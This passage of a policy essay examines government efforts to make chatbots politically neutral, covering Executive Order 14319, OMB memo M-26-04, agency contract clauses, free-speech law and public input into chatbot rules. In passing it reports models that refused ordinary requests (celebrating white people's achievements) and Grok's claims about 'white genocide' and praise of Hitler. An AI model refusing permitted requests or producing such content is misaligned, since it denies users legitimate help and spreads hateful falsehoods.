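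All five companies favour balance or non-partisanship in some form. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also want established facts stated plainly, but companies disagree about which sources can establish a fact. OpenAI gives more weight to views that reliable sources support, while xAI told Grok to distrust the media. Two chatbots could therefore each follow their own company's rules and still give different answers about whether a question is settled. A company can also change its rules whenever it likes, and users who object can stop using the chatbot but cannot vote on the rules.

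### The order on "woke AI"

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which President Trump signed as Executive Order 14319 on July 23, 2025, directs federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

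The order's ban on ideological judgments covers only intentional ones, so a leaning that nobody planned doesn't violate it. Vendors can meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgments by releasing the system prompt, specifications or test results. An agency might therefore be able to buy a model with a declared leaning, although the order also requires a "neutral, nonpartisan" tool, which counts against that reading.

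The White House's Office of Management and Budget turned the order into instructions for agencies in December 2025, in a memo known as M-26-04 (Vought, 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*). The memo repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Whenever an agency buys a language model, it must ask the vendor for four things:

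- a policy on acceptable uses;
- a document summarising the model, the system or its data, including known risks and test scores;
- guidance for users;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

An agency that wants more assurance can ask for system prompts, details of content filters and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. The memo suggests testing pairs of prompts on political topics, much as Anthropic does, but sets no pass mark. Agencies should make these requirements a condition of payment, so they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a breach. Under the order, the vendor then pays for removing the model.

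The memo exempts AI that contractors use only for their own administration. It also exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles to them. It lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise. Hickok (2026) objects that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to little scrutiny. The first objection resembles Hall's about companies that grade their own chatbots, but it is stronger here because the vendor's payment may depend on the grade.

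### From principles to contracts

Agencies then had to write the principles into contracts, and their clauses are quite different. The strictest of those discussed here is in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May letter to its contracting officers. Unless a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective, the vendor's system must not favour or disfavour any party, ideology or viewpoint. Because the clause requires equal treatment, an unintended leaning breaches it as much as a deliberate one. The vendor must also warn the department before making changes likely to affect neutrality. The clause does not cover the contracts under which outside organisations run most of the department's laboratories.

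The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for federal agencies, moved in the other direction. Its March 2026 draft named DEI as a prohibited dogma, according to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*. The June draft barred contractors from embedding partisan judgments through fine-tuning, system prompts or the choice of training data (Venable, 2026). The government could test models without warning and had to reveal its test questions only if it used the results against the contractor, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*.

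The final clause came out at the end of September and took effect on October 19. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that it no longer bans partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective on factual questions and open about uncertainty. The government can still test the model for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. It can also suspend use of the model at any time, whereas the June draft tied suspension to unresolved performance problems.

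A contractor has seven days to report a change that makes the model's answers materially more biased or less truthful. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) points out that this period starts when the contractor identifies the change, so the government may already have been using the altered model for weeks. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, contractors must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, and the clause overrides any conflicting terms of service.

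Zava also notes that the government can test the system as its employees actually use it. A system prompt can change a chatbot's political answers considerably, so testing the model without it might reveal little about the product an agency bought.

The Pentagon's guidance, dated October 20, gives buyers a form for choosing how much information to demand, standard wording for requests to vendors, and contract language (Harper 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Compliance with the order and memo is mandatory, but buyers can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase. In January, a Pentagon strategy memo had ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days and made objectivity a primary criterion for purchases. A critic in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader* called that deadline unrealistic for such a difficult problem, and *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal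 commentary, criticizes the strategy for not defining the term.

| | Energy Department | GSA | Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the vendor must do | Keep default answers from favouring any party, ideology or viewpoint | Make reasonable efforts to be accurate and objective | Show that the model follows the order's two principles |
| How the agency judges | Vendor's own tests, repeated yearly | Government tests, plus vendor's documents on request | Documents that the vendor submits |
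| What follows a breach | Notice and time to fix it, then withheld payment, suspension or termination | Suspension or termination, with removal costs capped at 25% of the order's value | Whatever the individual contract provides |

For a $2 million order, GSA's cap would limit the contractor's share of the removal costs to $500,000.

A vendor that sells the same model to all three departments therefore faces three standards under one executive order. None sets a numerical threshold, so officials could cite whichever bias test supported the decision they wanted.

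### Does the requirement take a side?

Civil servants use language models to draft letters, summarise public comments and answer questions about benefits. A politically biased model could skew this work, which taxpayers of every party pay for. The case for neutrality is stronger for government than for a private company, because people can't avoid the office that handles their pension. Supporters of the order therefore have a good reason to want neutral tools in government.

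Critics object to how the order describes bias. It calls DEI one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies and treats concepts such as unconscious bias, systemic racism and "transgenderism" as part of it. All three of its examples of bad behaviour show a model favouring the left. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, another refused to celebrate white people's achievements, and a third advised against misgendering someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The order does not mention that Grok had made claims about "white genocide" two months earlier and praised Hitler two weeks earlier.

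The wording could also bring the two principles into conflict. In an experiment published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent made-up CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. Applicants with typically white names got about 50% more replies than equally qualified applicants with typically Black names. If a federal employee asks whether employers discriminate by race, a truthful answer should mention results like this. A vendor that had read the order's list of suspect concepts might prefer a model that leaves them out.

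Defenders can reply that the list is in the order's preamble, and that the rule itself forbids manipulating answers, not reporting evidence. M-26-04 dropped the reference to DEI, and the Energy Department's clause protects every party and viewpoint equally. This wording largely answers the charge of partisanship on paper, but it doesn't show that officials will enforce the rule against models that lean right. The government also has a possible conflict of interest. Six months before the order, City Journal's essay warned that Musk's ties to the administration would invite such suspicions because he owned a company that sells a rival model.

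The next administration would also inherit this vague standard. A Democratic president could keep the order's structure, replace "DEI" with "climate denial", and cite different anecdotes. Conservatives who trust the present officials to recognise ideology therefore have reason to want a definition that would still protect them under different officials.

### Can contractors comply?

Companies that sell AI to the government complained that they could not control what the order regulates. GSA received more than 75 comments on its June draft. Palantir, which sells software that runs other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for every aspect of how someone else's model behaves. A coalition of contractors wrote that firms in this position "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns,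 comments show*).

No one can guarantee neutrality, so the complaint was fair against any rule that required a guarantee, but it is weaker against a duty to make reasonable efforts. A reseller can't retrain GPT-5.4, but it can add a system prompt and test the result. In Stray and colleagues' survey, a simple instruction made that model's answers almost equally acceptable to liberals and conservatives. Agencies could help by publishing sample questions and stating how large a difference they would tolerate.

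GSA's final clause drops most references to "unbiased AI principles". Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, responded with "Hallelujah" and thinks the changes show how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and contractually (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). GSA can't abandon the principles altogether while the order stands, and contractors must still document their testing against the principles on request.

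The same article quotes two advocates who worry about the remaining vagueness. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She fears officials could label whatever they dislike as ideological and refuse to work with the AI company. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final clause still leaves some room for political pressure, though less than the drafts did.

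A similar uncertainty affects companies that test their models for racial or sexual bias, as state laws increasingly require. Baker Botts warned that under the March draft, officials might treat this testing as prohibited ideology. The final clause omits the ban, which makes that less likely, but a cautious company could still test less.

Replacing neutrality with accuracy also has a drawback, because a chatbot could report every fact about the death penalty correctly and still recommend abolition. The duty of reasonable efforts in the final GSA clause wouldn't clearly prevent this, although the government's own tests might flag the recommendation. GSA made its standard more workable partly by leaving out the value disputes where people most want neutrality.

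### Buying a model and regulating speech

A government has more freedom when it chooses what to buy than when it tells companies what to publish. The Energy Department can insist on neutral software, just as it can insist on a neutral press release, because its employees will use the software for government work. A law requiring every chatbot in the country to be neutral would regulate private speech, if a chatbot's answers count as speech.

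The most relevant Supreme Court decision is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting how large social media platforms could remove or demote users' posts, partly because legislators believed the platforms silenced conservatives. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. In guidance to those courts, Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform exercises editorial judgment, as a newspaper does, when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. She added that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance".

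Those words seem to rule out a general law requiring chatbots to be neutral. Eugene Volokh, a free-speech scholar, told the Hoover Institution conference in March 2025 that such a law would probably violate the First Amendment. He expected the Constitution to protect most of what AI models produce, including false statements that are not defamatory.

*Moody* did not decide this, however. The case concerned how platforms handle posts that people wrote, and no person writes a chatbot's answer. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who agreed with the majority, asked in a separate opinion whether a company is still expressing itself if it lets an AI model decide which posts are hateful. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the output of Character.AI's chatbots as protected speech.

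Legal protection for a chatbot's political leaning may depend on where the leaning comes from. A company that writes a constitution and trains its chatbot to follow it has made choices much like an editor's. An unwanted leaning picked up from web text is harder to describe as the company's message. If courts reasoned this way, a deliberately conservative or progressive chatbot would have stronger protection than one that leans by accident. The executive order, by contrast, singles out intentional judgments, which it can do because it concerns government purchases.

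The government faces limits even as a buyer. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let it forbid staff in a federally funded family-planning programme from counselling patients about abortion. But in 1996 the Court held that officials generally can't end a contract to punish a contractor for speaking on public issues. In 2013 it struck down a rule that required groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS abroad to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule controlled what they said outside the programme.

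These cases suggest a distinction between the product an agency buys and the vendor's other products. An agency may require a neutral system prompt in its own version of Claude or Grok. It would find it much harder to justify cancelling a contract because it disliked the vendor's public chatbot's answers about the president.

The line is harder to draw for conditions on training. The order covers how developers build a model, and GSA's June draft extended to the choice of training data. Because a company usually trains one large model and sells it to everyone, such conditions would change the answers that ordinary users get, while a condition on the system prompt or other settings affects only the government's copy. Agencies that want to avoid the constitutional problem should therefore rely on settings wherever they can. The Energy Department's clause allows this by listing "configuration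 adjustments" among the ways to correct a bias.

### Would one standard end the variety?

The offsetting argument applies only if chatbots give different default answers. The order leaves room for such differences because it says the government "should be hesitant" to regulate models in the private market. If agencies bought neutral tools while companies offered the public whatever they liked, the result would resemble Germany's rules for public and private broadcasters.

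Companies may still change their public chatbots to please the government. City Journal's essay predicted that AI companies would correct themselves if they expected the new administration to disapprove of their models' politics, but doubted whether the changes would be more than cosmetic. The government could get such changes without issuing an order that someone could challenge in court. A company with a large federal contract has a reason to avoid annoying the officials who can suspend the contract.

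If this pressure worked on every company, any slant in the officials' idea of neutrality would reach every user, and comparing chatbots would no longer reveal it.

The loss would be smaller than the offsetting argument implies, because most of today's variety is among chatbots that lean the same way. A standard for default answers could also let a chatbot argue for socialism or libertarianism when a user asks. The Energy Department's clause makes an exception for such requests, so it restricts only slants that users didn't choose.

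Other governments can impose standards too. Since 2023, China has required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". M-26-04 treats such rules as a possible source of bias, and lets agencies ask which changes a vendor made to comply with a foreign government. A company that sells in many countries can't meet every government's idea of neutrality with a single model, so it must either make different versions or choose which government to satisfy. Each government that sets its own standard also makes it harder to object when others do the same.

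### Asking the public

Companies can also ask users what rules their chatbots should follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The organisers grouped people who voted alike, kept statements that were popular across the groups, and turned them into a set of principles. About half of the ideas in these principles matched Anthropic's own rules at the time. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on balanced information that reflects all sides.

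Anthropic then trained one small model on the public's principles and another on the company's own principles. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test and was about as capable as the other. The two models' political opinions were similar, so asking for balance in the principles did not noticeably change the model's leaning. A company that consults the public about its rules still has to test whether the chatbot follows them.

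OpenAI took a more limited approach in 2025. It asked about 1,000 people in several countries to judge possible answers to difficult requests and compared their judgments with the Model Spec. It then adopted some of the changes that the results suggested and rejected or postponed others. Companies have good reasons to keep a veto, since a majority might vote for something dangerous or illegal, but participants who can't bind the company only advise it.

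Alice Siu of Stanford and Bailey Flanigan of MIT described a stronger version at the Hoover conference, in which recruited users make controversial decisions for a technology platform. Siu's laboratory runs deliberative polls, which give a representative group balanced briefing material and time for discussion before they vote. This addresses a weakness of ordinary surveys, in which people answer questions they have hardly thought about. But somebody has to write the briefing material, and a slant in it could influence the result.

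Public input can also make chatbots more restrictive. Jacob Mchangama, who studies free speech at Vanderbilt University, told the same conference that people tolerate controversial content less when AI produces it than when humans do. A public vote might therefore bar chatbots from writing harsh satire of politicians that the same voters would defend in a newspaper.

How organisers count votes matters as much as whom they ask. Under simple majority rule, the larger party could write the definition of neutrality, which is what critics fear would happen if government set it. Anthropic's organisers reduced this risk by looking for support across groups, and Stray and colleagues' maximum equal approval reduces it by giving each side's approval equal weight. Both methods produce a standard that neither side could have imposed alone, which gives it a better claim to settle disputes about values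 than one set by a company or a president.

Approval can't settle questions of fact. If most participants on both sides believed a false claim about vaccines, a chatbot that followed them would mislead everyone equally. A company could let the public decide how its chatbot should present the two sides of the death penalty, but leave the evidence on deterrence to researchers whose work outsiders can check.
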